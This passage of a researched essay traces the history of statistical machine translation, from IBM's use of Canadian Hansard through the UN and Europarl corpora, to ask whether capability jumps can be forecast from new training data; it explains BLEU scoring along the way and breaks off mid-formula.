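# Can jumps in AI capability be foreseen from new sources of training data? The case of machine translation

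## Parallel text, translation scores and two ways to forecast

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate from one language into another. For a long time, commercial systems relied on dictionaries and grammar rules entered by hand. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began to build systems that learned from existing human translations, and that approach took over the field in the early 2000s. The translations came at first from the records of the Canadian Parliament, which appear in English and French, then from bodies such as the United Nations, and later from sentence pairs that software found on the web. Since about 2016, these systems have used neural networks.

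Parallel text is the same text in two languages, matched document by document or sentence by sentence. Monolingual text is text in one language with no translation attached.

If AI systems improve because new training data arrive, someone who tracks the data might foresee the improvements, including sudden jumps that could not be predicted from past scores. Machine translation is a good test case because its main data sources have names and dates, and researchers have scored their systems in roughly the same way since 2002.

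### From sentence pairs to a dictionary

Och (2005), in *Statistical Machine Translation*, a conference tutorial by a Google researcher, illustrated the learning with three short German sentences and their translations. Three pairs built on the same pattern will do here:

| German | English |
|---|---|
| das Haus ist alt | the house is old |
| das Buch ist blau | the book is blue |
| das blaue Haus ist klein | the blue house is small |

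A program needs no knowledge of either language to count how often two words appear in the same sentence pair. "Haus" appears with "house" in two pairs, with "old", "blue" and "small" in one each, and with "book" in none. Unfortunately, it also appears with "the" and "is" in two pairs each, because those words are in every English sentence in the example.

In *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, an early outline of IBM's method, Brown, Cocke and colleagues corrected for how common each English word is, because "the" would otherwise have the highest count for almost any French word. Each time the German word "Haus" occurs, every word in the matching English sentence gets an equal share of the credit, a quarter each in a four-word sentence. For each English word, the program averages these shares over all occurrences of "Haus", then divides by the share that word gets for an average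 German word. A result of 1 means no association.

On these three pairs, "house" scores 1.46, and "the" and "is" each score 0.98. But "old" scores 1.63, more than "house", because it occurs only once and happens to be opposite "Haus". Adding a fourth pair, such as "das Haus" and "the house", would raise "house" to 1.58 and lower "old" to 1.25. It would also help show whether "das" means "the" or "is", which the first three pairs leave open because each contains "das", "ist", "the" and "is".

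The IBM group went beyond this correction by estimating a dictionary and the word matches together, since each can be worked out from the other. The program starts with neither, so it treats all matches within a sentence pair as equally likely, builds a rough dictionary from them, uses that to improve the matches, and repeats until the numbers settle. Over these rounds, "das" comes to account for most occurrences of "the", which leaves less of "the" to credit to "Haus".

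A puzzle in Knight's *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Machine Translation* shows how much the result depends on having enough sentence pairs. It consists of twelve pairs in two invented languages, from which a patient reader can work out nearly the whole dictionary. Knight notes that if two of the twelve are removed, the reader can no longer settle the matches in the rest.

### Two models, two kinds of text

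A dictionary with probabilities is not yet a translator, because it gives little help with word order. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, treated translation as a choice among all possible sentences. Write f for the foreign sentence and e for a candidate English one. The system should pick the e that is most probable given f, and by Bayes' theorem

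p(e|f) = p(e) × p(f|e) / p(f).

The bottom term is the same for every candidate, so the system can ignore it and pick the e that maximises

**p(e) × p(f|e).**

The factor p(f|e), the translation model, is the probability that a translator would produce f from e. The factor p(e), the language model, is the probability that e occurs as an English sentence. For "das blaue Haus", a translation model that only matches words gives "the blue house" and "the house blue" the same value, but the language model gives "the blue house" a higher probability because "blue house" is far more common in English than "house blue". "The blue book" is equally good English, but the translation model gives it a value near zero because "Haus" hardly ever corresponds to "book".

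Brown and colleagues tested how well a language model could recover word order. They cut 38 English sentences of ten words or fewer into separate words and had a model of three-word sequences put each sentence back together. It restored 24 exactly and another eight with the meaning intact. They expected much worse results on longer sentences.

The two models need different text. The language model needs only monolingual English, which is plentiful, but the translation model needs parallel text. In 2005 Och put the web's supply of monolingual text at well over 200 billion words, while the cleaned Arabic–English parallel text that researchers could get from the main distributor came to a little over 150 million. Forecasters who predict the effect of "more data" therefore have to say which kind they mean. Neural systems later replaced the two-part formula with a single network, but parallel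 text remained scarcer than monolingual text.

### How BLEU scores a translation

Since 2002 the usual measure of quality has been BLEU, an automatic score for the overlap between a machine translation and one or more human translations, called references. The program counts runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the machine's output and asks what fraction of each also occurs in a reference. It gives credit for each stretch of a reference only once, so an output that merely repeated "the" seven times would earn one match out of seven. With p1 to p4 for the four fractions,

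BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4).

BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. When the output is shorter, it equals e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference.

Och's tutorial has an example small enough to score by hand. The machine's output is "japan is still the biggest trading partner", and the references are:

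1. japan remained the biggest trading partner
2. japan is still the largest trade partner
3. japan still remains the number one trade partner

| Length of run | Matches in any of the three references | Matches in reference 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 2 words | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 3 words | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 words | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| BLEU | 0.795 | 0.435 |

The output and reference 2 both have seven words, so no penalty applies. A penalty does apply when the fragment "the biggest trading partner" is scored against reference 1. Every run of words in it matches, but the fragment has four words and the reference has six, so the penalty factor is e^(−0.5) and the score is 0.607.

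Researchers often multiply the score by 100 and report it in points. In the example above, the same translation scored 79.5 points with three references and 43.5 with one.

BLEU works on large tests but is unreliable on single sentences. Two other outputs in Och's example are "japan will continue to be partner big" and "ukraine won 2:1 against poland". Both score zero because neither shares two consecutive words with any reference, though only the first is about the right subject. Och reported that over a whole test, BLEU agreed well with human judgments of the systems of the time. Even on a 20,000-word test, though, a difference had to be about one point to be meaningful.

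### Why scores from different tests do not compare

Extra references also raise scores on full-sized tests. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one English–Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. The Arabic and Chinese tests from NIST, the American standards agency, came with four references, and scores in the high 40s on them gave people the impression that translation of those languages was going unusually well.

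Scores also differ between languages. In Post's table, one online system, scored the same way on the 2017 tests, got 17.9 from English into Latvian and 36.9 from Russian into English. This doesn't mean the system was twice as good at Russian. Och estimated what human translators would score on the 2005 NIST tests by comparing the reference translations with one another, and got 63 for Arabic and 55 for Chinese, so the same score is a different distance from human performance in each language.

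Scores also depend on how the reference translation is prepared. Before scoring, a program splits it into words, and may also convert capitals to lowercase or break up compounds. Post found that these choices alone could change a score by up to 1.8 points, more than the improvement many papers reported, and papers often did not state which choices they had made.

Scores are safe to compare only when the systems were evaluated on the same test, with the same references and the same processing. A trend drawn through scores from several years becomes less reliable the more the tests differ.

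Even so, BLEU scores are the record we have, since until recently nearly every paper in the field reported them (*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, 2026). BLEU becomes less useful as translations improve. Och already knew of tests on which machines scored higher than the estimate for human translators, though readers still found the machine output worse. By 2025 the field's own comparison of measures included BLEU only as a baseline. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that judges built on large language models were best at ranking whole systems, though simpler measures beat them on individual passages. For the annual contest between translation systems at WMT, the organisers of the *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026) planned to have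 people rate practically every entry and to do without human reference translations for many language pairs. BLEU can't be calculated without a reference, so evidence for recent years has to come from human ratings.

### What counts as a jump

A jump is a gain on a task well above the previous trend on the same test. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 2 points a year and is now 40. On that trend, it would reach 42 next year. If the best system scores 48 instead, the excess is 6 points, or three years of progress at the old rate.

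The practice of measuring a jump in years of earlier progress comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden advances across the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated until 2020, lists ten events that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Measuring in years makes very different technologies comparable, but when the earlier trend is nearly flat, even a modest gain equals decades of progress. Many translation tests also have only a few years of scores, which leaves the earlier rate uncertain. The size of the gain in points therefore matters too, and a gain close to BLEU's one-point noise does not count as a jump.

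### Three dates for one body of text

There are at least three ways to date the arrival of the data, and a forecast can look good or bad depending on which one its judge uses.

Text can exist long before machines can read it. The idea of translating by statistics goes back to 1949, when there was already plenty of translated literature, including Knight's example of Tolstoy in Russian and English. Brown and colleagues blamed the failure of that first attempt more on weak computers and the lack of machine-readable text than on the theoretical objections people raised at the time.

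Machine-readable text may still need processing before it can be used at scale. Canadian law requires the proceedings of Parliament in both English and French, and by 1990 the IBM group had about 100 million words of the English, with the corresponding French, in computer-readable form. But the translators had not worked sentence by sentence, so the group needed a program to match the sentences. It extracted about three million pairs, of which the first experiment used 40,000, just over 1%. Matching is harder on the web, where a program may first have to compare every document with every other to find which are translations.

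For forecasting, the relevant lead time runs from when the data become usable to the gain that depends on them. Almost any lead time looks like decades if it is counted from when the text first existed, while counting from when the winning system used the text always makes data and gain coincide, so it can't show whether the data gave advance warning.

### Two forecasters and how to judge them

Trend extrapolation extends a line fitted to past scores. It needs a few years of results on comparable tests but no explanation of what caused them. A data-tracking forecast uses what training data exist, or soon will, and how much such data have helped before. The size of past gains usually comes from a learning curve, a plot of a system's quality against the amount of training data. On many of these curves, each doubling of the data adds a roughly constant number of points. Och's tutorial contained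 both kinds of forecast, with straight lines through the NIST scores of 2002 to 2005 and a measured gain per doubling of the data.

In the example above, suppose that each doubling of parallel text has added 3 points and that a new collection will bring the total to four times its present size. That is two doublings, so the data-tracking forecast is 46, while the trend forecast is 42. If the score comes in at 48, data tracking missed by 2 points and the trend by 6. If it comes in at 42, the trend was exactly right and data tracking predicted a jump that didn't happen. If the score reaches 48 but six years late, the data-tracking forecast was nearly right about the size and badly wrong about the date, and the old trend would have passed 48 by then even without the new data.

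Three criteria for judging a forecast follow from these cases. It should correctly predict the date of the gain to within a year or two, its size in points on a named test, and its direction, meaning that scores would leave the trend and for which languages. A forecaster who knows that a big collection is coming but has no learning curve can meet only the last criterion. The forecast must rest on what people could have known beforehand, so a learning curve measured after the gain does not count.

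Extending a trend line never predicts a jump, so it raises no false alarms but misses every jump. Someone who predicts a jump whenever a large dataset appears will catch many real ones but may be wrong most of the time. Checking this requires counting the datasets after which little changed, and histories of breakthroughs tend to leave those out. AI Impacts' list has a similar limit. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the search began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, so the list can show that jumps happen but is little help in estimating how often a promising development fails to produce one.

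## 1949 to 1994: the Canadian parliamentary record and the first statistical translators

### Weaver's proposal

In March 1947 Warren Weaver, an American mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, to ask whether translation might be a problem in code-breaking. On this view, a Russian article was really English written in strange symbols. Wiener doubted it, replying that "the boundaries of words in different languages are too vague" (quoted in Sharman, 1990, *An Introduction to Statistical Machine Translation*). Weaver set out the idea anyway in a memorandum of July 1949, which effectively launched American research on machine translation, according to Hutchins in *Fifty Years of the Computer and Translation*.

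Two of Weaver's suggestions look much like what IBM did forty years later. One was to determine the meaning of an ambiguous word from the N words on either side of it, and to find how large N must be for a given accuracy. The other came from communication engineering, where a receiver may never recover a noisy message perfectly but can keep its errors to a chosen rate.

Few people followed up these ideas. In *Developments in MT Research in the US*, Wilks (1993) mentions a 1956 article that proposed exploiting the predictability of language but contained almost no experiments. After Noam Chomsky's work of the late 1950s, most linguists turned away from statistics. Weak computers were the other obstacle. Sharman estimated that computing power and storage grew by five or six orders of magnitude between Weaver's time and 1990.

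In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, concluded that years of machine translation research had produced nothing useful, and federal funding stopped, according to Wired (2000). Wilks points out that the committee objected on economic grounds, because machines could not compete with human translators at the same quality.

### How IBM got the Canadian record

Canada's constitution of 1867 requires Parliament to keep its records in both English and French. Government translators work overnight on the report of its debates, known as Hansard, translating English speeches into French and French ones into English so that both versions are ready the next morning. The result is a very large parallel text that the Canadian state had already paid to produce for its own reasons.

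Part of the parliamentary record was on computer by the 1980s. According to the Canadian magazine The Walrus, a magnetic tape with fourteen years of debates reached IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, in the mid-1980s. Mitchell, in *Whether Something Works*, traced one of IBM's training sentences to the Hansard of 6 May 1974, so the electronic text goes back at least to that year's debates.

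The group that received the parliamentary record worked on speech recognition. Since the early 1970s they had treated a recording as a noisy signal and looked for the word sequence that most probably produced it. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that he and his colleague Robert Mercer began to look for other uses of these methods in the mid-1980s, and that work on translation started in 1987. They used the same formula with different letters, and a French sentence took the place of the recording. The group chose English as the output because they could judge its quality, and French as the input because it is close to English, though none of them spoke it.

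Accounts differ on whether the IBM group chose to work on translation before it found the data. Jelinek said the group chose the problem and then looked for text, and he said of finding Hansard, "Luck was with us." According to The Walrus, John Cocke, an IBM computer scientist, got talking on a plane with someone who apparently worked for the Canadian government, and learned that the debates existed in computer-readable form in both languages. A tape of them arrived some time later, and nobody has found a record of anyone requesting it or giving permission to send it. The group first used only the English half, to build a spell-checker, until Cocke pressed them to compare the two languages. Peter Brown, one of the researchers, said they "happened to be in the right place at the right time."

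The difference matters somewhat to a forecaster. In Jelinek's version, the method was ready and lacked only data, so a new dataset should have a quick effect. In the other, IBM had the data for a while before anyone thought of using them for translation. In both versions, IBM got the tape by chance.

### Working out which words match

Brown and colleagues published their outline in 1988, when the project was less than a year old and had not yet translated anything. They had 30 million words of Hansard and wanted to use them to build a dictionary with translation probabilities. They assumed that each French word produces one English word or none, and that this English word may be accompanied by others. In a later argument about datasets, the 1988 paper marks the start of the 17 years before the breakthrough.

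They started from the association scores described earlier and kept the 20 best English candidates for each French word. In each round, the program found the most probable set of matches for every sentence pair, assumed those matches were correct, and re-estimated the dictionary from them.

The resulting dictionary was good, with visible traces of its source. It translated "gens" as "people" with a probability of 0.78. In the other direction, it translated "people" as "les" (0.27), "gens" (0.24), "personnes" (0.10) and "canadiens" (0.03). "Les" ranks so high because French usually puts an article before a plural noun where English has none. "Canadiens" appears because the speakers were Canadian politicians.

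The group sent the work to a 1988 conference. An anonymous reviewer wrote, in a review that Jelinek kept, that "the crude force of computers is not science", but the paper still appeared at the conference.

The group soon stopped treating the best guess as fact and instead divided the credit among all possible matches, as outlined earlier. The sentence pairs "la Chambre" with "the House" and "la loi" with "the law" are enough to show the arithmetic. If t(f|e) is the probability that the English word e becomes the French word f, every t starts at 1/3 because there are three French words.

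1. Each French word has one unit of credit, which the program shares among the English words in the same pair in proportion to their current t. In the first round every share is 1/2.
2. The program adds up the shares. "The" collects 1 from "la", which occurs in both pairs, and 1/2 each from "Chambre" and "loi".
3. It divides by the total for that English word, here 2. So t(la|the) is now 1/2, and t(Chambre|the) is 1/4.
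4. It repeats the steps with the new values. "House" now has twice as strong a claim on "Chambre" as "the" does, and so gets two thirds of the credit for it.

| After round | "the" as "la" | "the" as "Chambre" | "House" as "Chambre" | "House" as "la" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

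If the rounds continue, the probabilities of the correct matches approach 1 and those of the others approach 0. Each round makes the observed translations more probable under the model.

This is the simplest of five models that IBM trained one after another. Apart from a factor for sentence length, Model 1 gives a French sentence f of m words, as the translation of an English sentence e of l words, the probability

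p(f|e) ∝ ∏ⱼ [t(fⱼ|e₁) + t(fⱼ|e₂) + … + t(fⱼ|eₗ)],

where j runs over the m French words. Word order plays no part in it. The later models, which Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, summarise, add what is missing:

- **Model 2** adds position. It has a probability that the word in place j of a French sentence of length m matches the word in place i of an English one of length l.
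- **Model 3** adds fertility, the number of French words that one English word yields. "Not" usually yields two, "ne" and "pas".
- **Model 4** lets the position depend on the kind of word, using about 50 classes of words in each language that another statistical program worked out.
- **Model 5** rules out impossible arrangements, such as two French words in the same place.

The order matters because this kind of training improves a model step by step from wherever it starts and can get stuck at a mediocre solution. Model 1 has only one best solution and can't get stuck, so its result is a safe starting point for Model 2, whose result is then the starting point for Model 3, and so on.

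Fertility gives a good idea of how closely the models followed Hansard. Training matched the single word "starred" with "marquées de un astérisque", because members may mark a question with a star to ask for a spoken answer. Mitchell notes that the phrase also occurs in a fixed heading of the record, which reflects parliamentary procedure more than French. "Hear" mostly became "bravo", since English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!". The model handled the doubled word by letting one "hear" produce "bravo" and the other nothing.

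### The first translations

The group's 1990 paper contained the first translations, though the task was much smaller than the size of the corpus would suggest. They limited the system to the 1,000 most common English words and trained the translation model on the 117,000 sentence pairs that the small English and French vocabularies covered completely. They then had it translate 73 new French sentences from Hansard.

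Four of the 73 translations matched the official version exactly, and 18 had the same meaning in other words. Another 13 were possible translations of the French but differed in meaning from the official version. The group counted all 35, or 48%, as reasonable. Of the rest, 11 were sensible English but wrong, and 27 were ungrammatical. Correcting the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 for typing the translations from scratch.

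The result was modest. The material was easy, with a small vocabulary and familiar subject matter, and the definition of success was generous. But the researchers had achieved this result in about three years without writing a grammar.

### Candide against Systran

In 1991 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding three translation projects, including IBM's Candide, and tested them side by side. It also tested existing systems as a benchmark, including Systran, a commercial rule-based translator that some people considered the best in the world.

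*Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) reports that the test passages came from news about business mergers and acquisitions. These were hard for a system trained on parliamentary debate to translate. Readers who knew only English rated each sentence for fluency (how good the English was). They also compared the output piece by piece with a human translation to rate its adequacy (how much of the content it preserved). The organisers turned the ratings into scores between 0 and 1.

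| | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |

Candide produced better English but lost more of the meaning. Its division into two models probably explains much of this. The language model could learn from business news, but the parallel text was nearly all Hansard, which contains little about takeover bids. The 1992 figures are tentative, because the organisers adopted these two measures only afterwards and tried them on saved output. They used nine readers, and the results varied widely between passages.

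Both systems improved in a year, and Candide narrowed the gap in adequacy from 0.111 to 0.073. On IBM's own test of 100 Hansard sentences of up to 15 words, correct translations rose from 45 to 62.

New parallel text does not seem to have been the main reason for the gain. *Candide* (DellaPietra and DellaPietra, 1994) lists larger vocabularies, better handling of names, numbers and word endings, a translation model that took context into account, and a language model that could connect distant words. It also reports retraining everything on more text, but the addition it names is 100 million words of English-only news. Someone who watched only the supply of parallel text would have had no reason to expect a gain that year.

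For the test of January 1994, the organisers invited more commercial systems and made half of the passages general news. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports the scores, including those from a comprehension test in which readers answered multiple-choice questions about each translated passage. On comprehension, Socatra's production system XLT scored 0.851, Candide 0.781 and Systran 0.684, the lowest of the French systems. XLT also beat Candide on the other two measures, fluency (0.554 to 0.524) and adequacy (0.786 to 0.638). Seven years after IBM began, its system was therefore competitive with commercial products but worse than the best of them. This was quick progress for a new method, but not a jump in the quality of machine translation.

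### Wilks's objection and Mercer's forecast

Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist and the main spokesman for the other side, thought IBM had done better than sceptics expected but saw two limits.

One was a ceiling on quality. In his account, purely statistical methods had levelled off at about 40% of sentences translated acceptably, after which IBM added word-ending tables, sense labels and other linguistic knowledge. He compared this to the folk tale about soup made from a stone, in which all the flavour comes from the other ingredients. He also doubted that a model of three-word sequences could ever handle connections between distant words in a sentence, and thought longer sequences impractical. Even three-word sequences were sparse in Candide's English training text. Berger and colleagues counted 75 million different ones, 71% of which occurred only once.

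The other limit was economic. IBM's method relied on about 100 million words per language, and few bilingual collections that large existed for the languages in which people needed machine translation. Building them by hand would raise the cost of the method. Where they existed, Systran was already fairly good, so IBM's system would have to become clearly better than Systran to make commercial sense. Customers also wanted specialised translation, for airline reservations or bank bills, and Hansard was very general.

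Others at the time saw the same bottleneck. Whitecomb (1992), in *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground*, reported from a Montreal conference that the IBM group and its rivals at Bell Labs were still working on Hansard, as IBM had been five years before. Lynette Hirschman of MIT told the meeting that the cost of obtaining and aligning parallel text was holding the approach back. Mercer proposed starting with one language pair.

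Mercer also forecast there that rule-based methods would be abandoned within five years. He based this on speech recognition, which had improved dramatically after researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistics, and on everybody now having plenty of computing power. He did not use a learning curve for translation or a list of coming datasets. He was right about the direction, but statistical systems took over only in the early 2000s, much later than he predicted. He was far less sure in a separate exchange at the conference about the system's errors. Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) quotes him as answering, "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not."

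Wilks was in effect tracking data, and for the next few years he was the better guide. But he underestimated how much translation governments were already paying for. Sharman had pointed out in 1990 that the European Community and the United Nations were building large machine-readable collections in their main languages. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor of language data, soon began passing some of this material on to researchers, so nobody had to commission 100 million words of translation. Wilks's worry about specialised text held up better, as the merger passages had shown.

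### Canada had the text first

The breakthrough did not happen in Canada, which suggests that data alone was not enough. The Canadian government produced Hansard, the parliamentary record, employed its translators and badly wanted to automate their work. In August 1965 it committed 1.6 million Canadian dollars over five years to research at three universities, with the translation of Hansard as a main aim.

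One of the teams, Kathleen and Andrew Booth's at the University of Saskatchewan, took a statistical approach. It used how often parts of speech follow one another, and aimed for rough output that a person could correct. Kathleen Booth recalled that in 1972 theirs was the only group to demonstrate a working program. But "nobody took her seriously", according to Brian Harris, a linguist on the project, and their funding soon ended. The money went instead to the Montreal team, which wrote grammars and dictionaries and at one point had more than 25 people. It produced a successful translator for weather bulletins but never one for parliamentary debates, and the government closed the project in 1981.

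The Walrus attributes this to politics. The federal Translation Bureau cared about the quality of official French and didn't want rough drafts, whereas IBM was free to publish a system that got half of its short sentences wrong. This surely explains why Saskatchewan lost out to Montreal, but it doesn't show that Saskatchewan would have succeeded. The Booths' statistics were rudimentary, and the general method of repeated re-estimation that IBM relied on appeared in its standard form only in 1977. Training Candide on 2.2 million sentence pairs also took 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen IBM workstations of the early 1990s, or ten days with all of them running continuously. No Canadian university had comparable computing power in 1970.

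The owners of the best parallel text in the world worked on translation for sixteen years without achieving the result that IBM reached in about three. IBM had a tested method from speech recognition, fast computers and no obligation to produce anything usable. This suggests that a dataset means little for forecasting until it reaches people who know how to use it. An observer could have looked for such people, because the IBM group had been publishing its speech methods since 1975, but it was much harder to foresee that the tape would reach them.

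### The dates, and what a forecaster could have said in 1985

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Debates exist in both languages | Nineteenth century |
| Earliest debates known to be in IBM's electronic text | 1974 |
| The tape reaches IBM | Mid-1980s |
| IBM trains on matched sentences | By 1988 |
| First published translations | 1990 |
| Better fluency than Systran, lower adequacy | 1992 and 1993 |

The lead time from 1988 was two years to a working demonstration, four to beating a leading commercial system on one measure, and well over ten to replacing the rule-based systems. The gains of 1992 to 1994 can't count as a jump, because there was no earlier trend to compare them with. Before DARPA's tests, organisations each evaluated translation systems in their own way and often kept the results confidential.

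That would have been a problem for anyone extending a trend in 1985, because they had no trend line, only a general impression that rule-based systems were slowly improving with more work. Systran, for example, had been in development at the European Commission since 1976 (Pigott 1993, *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*). The natural forecast was that rule-based systems would still be ahead in the mid-1990s. For French into English, that forecast was about right.

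Someone tracking data in 1985 could have learned that Hansard was on computer in two languages, and that statistical models trained on large amounts of text had worked for speech recognition. They could reasonably have forecast that statistical translation would arrive first between French and English and do best on parliamentary language, and they would have been right. But they had no learning curve from which to estimate how good it would be. They could only have guessed the date, since electronic text of the debates may have existed for as long as a decade without affecting translation. They would probably also have expected the first results to come from Ottawa or Montreal.

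## 1994 to 2005: United Nations and European Parliament records

### Tapes from the United Nations

To repeat IBM's work in other languages, researchers needed more parallel text than most laboratories could afford to collect. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) began work at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992 to spread that cost. It collected text and distributed it to its members, which were universities, companies and government agencies.

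The United Nations was an obvious source because it translates its documents into six official languages. Dragon Systems, a speech-recognition company, obtained the first tapes in autumn 1993, and the LDC then took over the work. Graff (1994), in *Overview of the UN Parallel Text Corpus*, reported that the material arrived as about 92,000 files in English, French and Spanish, in the proprietary format of a Wang word processor. The file names did not indicate which files were translations of one another.

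The LDC matched the files using title codes and document numbers entered by the UN's typists. Typists were supposed to give every version of a document the same title code and to number the versions in a fixed order, with English first, French second and Spanish fourth. A document numbered 500 in English should be 501 in French and 503 in Spanish. Typists did not always follow these rules, since the fields never appeared in print and no editor checked them. The method matched about 60% of the archive, and Graff warned that some of the matches were wrong.

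The LDC released *UN Parallel Text (Complete)* in 1994. The corpus covers documents from 1988 to 1993 and has about 59 million words of English (Graff, 1994).

Early in 1994, Graff and Finch reported in *Multilingual Text Resources at the Linguistic Data Consortium* that the UN had also agreed to supply its Russian, Arabic and Chinese archives for the same years. Some of the Arabic had already come from Geneva, but none of the Chinese had.

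The LDC also hoped for text from Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, which worked in 47 languages. A 1948 law prohibited distributing this material inside the United States unless Congress made an exception. Congress had made only 32, all much narrower than the one the LDC wanted. One attempted amendment had failed, and a senator's staff were preparing another. A forecaster listing upcoming datasets in 1994 might well have included both the UN archives and Voice of America. When the LDC described its main institutional sources of parallel text twelve years later, it named the UN but not Voice of America.

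### Seven years with little to measure

The UN corpus had little visible effect on machine translation in the 1990s. Price was probably not the main reason, since a university could join the LDC for $2,000 in 1995, according to LINGUIST List's *LDC United Nations corpus*.

Och and nine colleagues gave a better explanation in their report on a 1999 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University. They wrote that statistical translation was still "very much a minority approach", partly because its mathematics was unfamiliar. The biggest barrier was the lack of shared software and data, which meant that anyone with a new idea first had to rebuild much of what IBM had done. The workshop participants wrote a free toolkit, Egypt, that could train IBM's models. Towards the end of the six weeks, they used it to build a Chinese–English translator in a day, with parallel text that the LDC had already collected.

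The toolkit gave other laboratories a working method before the text became available, as speech recognition had done for IBM. A forecaster in the late 1990s could have learned as much from the software's release as from the LDC's catalogue.

There was also no regular series of scores that could have shown a gain until NIST, the US standards agency, started its annual evaluation of machine translation in 2001.

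### Building a collection for Arabic and Chinese

Around 2000 DARPA started TIDES, a research programme that focused on translating Arabic and Chinese into English. According to Ma and Cieri's *Corpus Support for Machine Translation at LDC*, the LDC then had very little suitable text and did not know how much existed.

Paying by the word for all the training text would have been too expensive. Germann's *Building a Statistical Machine Translation System from Scratch* describes an experiment that began in autumn 2000. American agencies charged about 30 cents per English word to translate from Tamil, a language of southern India and Sri Lanka, so the 100 million words that worried Wilks would have cost $30 million. Germann's group hired four graduate students instead. They translated about 170 words an hour, a third of what the group had expected, and produced 24,000 words in six weeks.

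The LDC therefore went first to institutions that had already paid for translation, among them the UN, the European Union and the government of Hong Kong, which publishes almost all its official documents in Chinese and English. Ma's *Parallel Text Collections at Linguistic Data Consortium* reported that by 1999 the LDC was preparing Hong Kong's laws, press releases and legislative debates, the last a Chinese counterpart to Hansard. The laws alone came to 238,721 sentences in each language. The LDC also used software to look for translations on the web, and it paid translators where these sources fell short. Its staff checked about 1,200 words from each delivery by the paid translators and sent the whole delivery back if they found too many errors.

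Sentences in this material were harder to match with their translations than in cleaner collections, because translators and file conversions had dropped some of them. The LDC's matching program, Champollion, gave more weight to rare words. In a report on violence in Iraq, for example, a sentence about a bombing that killed 23 people is easier to match by "23" than by "Iraq", because "Iraq" occurs throughout the report.

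By the end of TIDES, the LDC had gathered 210 million words of parallel text for Chinese and English and 110 million for Arabic and English, according to Ma and Cieri. This answered much of Wilks's economic objection, at least for Chinese and Arabic, which the US government cared about.

The public catalogue was a poor guide to what researchers were using. It added some new text promptly, including Ma, Zakhary and Bamba's *Arabic News Translation Text Part 1* (2004) in September 2004 and the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Arabic English Parallel News Part 1* (2004) in October. But at least one research group trained on half of the UN's Arabic text for the 2004 NIST evaluation, and in 2006 Ma and Cieri still described that text as forthcoming. Outsiders had to wait for the Linguistic Data Consortium's *1993-2007 United Nations Parallel Text*, which appeared in 2013. The UN released its own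 official corpus in 2016, announced in Junczys-Dowmunt's *Official Release of the UN Parallel Corpus v1.0* (2016).

### Europarl and the languages DARPA left out

The European Parliament published its debates, its equivalent of Hansard, on its website in 11 languages and let anyone reproduce them with acknowledgement. Philipp Koehn, a computer scientist who wanted text for German–English translation, wrote a program to download them. The program had to fetch about 80,000 small files per language, which took several days each time.

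*Europarl* (Koehn, 2005) described the resulting corpus of parliamentary debates, which date back to 1996. The first release, in 2001, contained just over 20 million words per language. The second included debates up to 2003 and contained about 30 million. Sentences were easy to match across languages because the Parliament's paragraphs already corresponded and were only two to five sentences long.

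Koehn trained a system for each of the 110 combinations of source and target among eleven languages, which took about three weeks on 16 computers. Most of these combinations, such as Greek into Finnish, had attracted no research on statistical translation. Koehn remarked that building a system for a new pair had become mostly a matter of finding parallel text. According to Koehn (2006), a yearly contest for European languages began in 2005. It later became the WMT contest.

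BLEU scores ranged from 10.3 points for Dutch into Finnish to 40.2 for Spanish into French, although the amount of text varied little between language pairs. Translation from German into the other ten languages averaged 22.2, while translation from those languages into German averaged 17.7. Koehn attributed much of this variation to word endings. German marks case on articles, adjectives and nouns, and the system had no good way to choose the right form. Finnish attaches many of English's small words to the noun, so the Finnish text contains about five times as many different word forms as the English, and each occurs less often. BLEU also lowers these scores because it counts a word with the wrong ending as wrong.

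A forecaster could have predicted from the release of Europarl which languages would soon get statistical translators, but not how good the translations would be. Most of these language pairs had no earlier scores, so nobody can say whether the new systems were a jump in quality.

### From words to phrases

Translation methods had also changed since Candide. By 2005 the leading systems translated phrases, meaning any run of words, rather than single words. A program first matched the words in each sentence pair much as IBM had done, then collected all pairs of phrases that fitted those matches. It estimated the probability that an English phrase e corresponds to a foreign phrase f by counting:

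p(f|e) = (number of times f is matched with e) / (number of times e is matched with anything).

If "personal record" occurred eight times in matched phrases, six of them paired with "persönlicher Rekord", that translation would have a probability of 0.75. A phrase includes its word order and endings, which a system using a single-word dictionary has to determine each time.

These systems also replaced IBM's product of two models with a weighted sum. They picked the English sentence e with the highest value of

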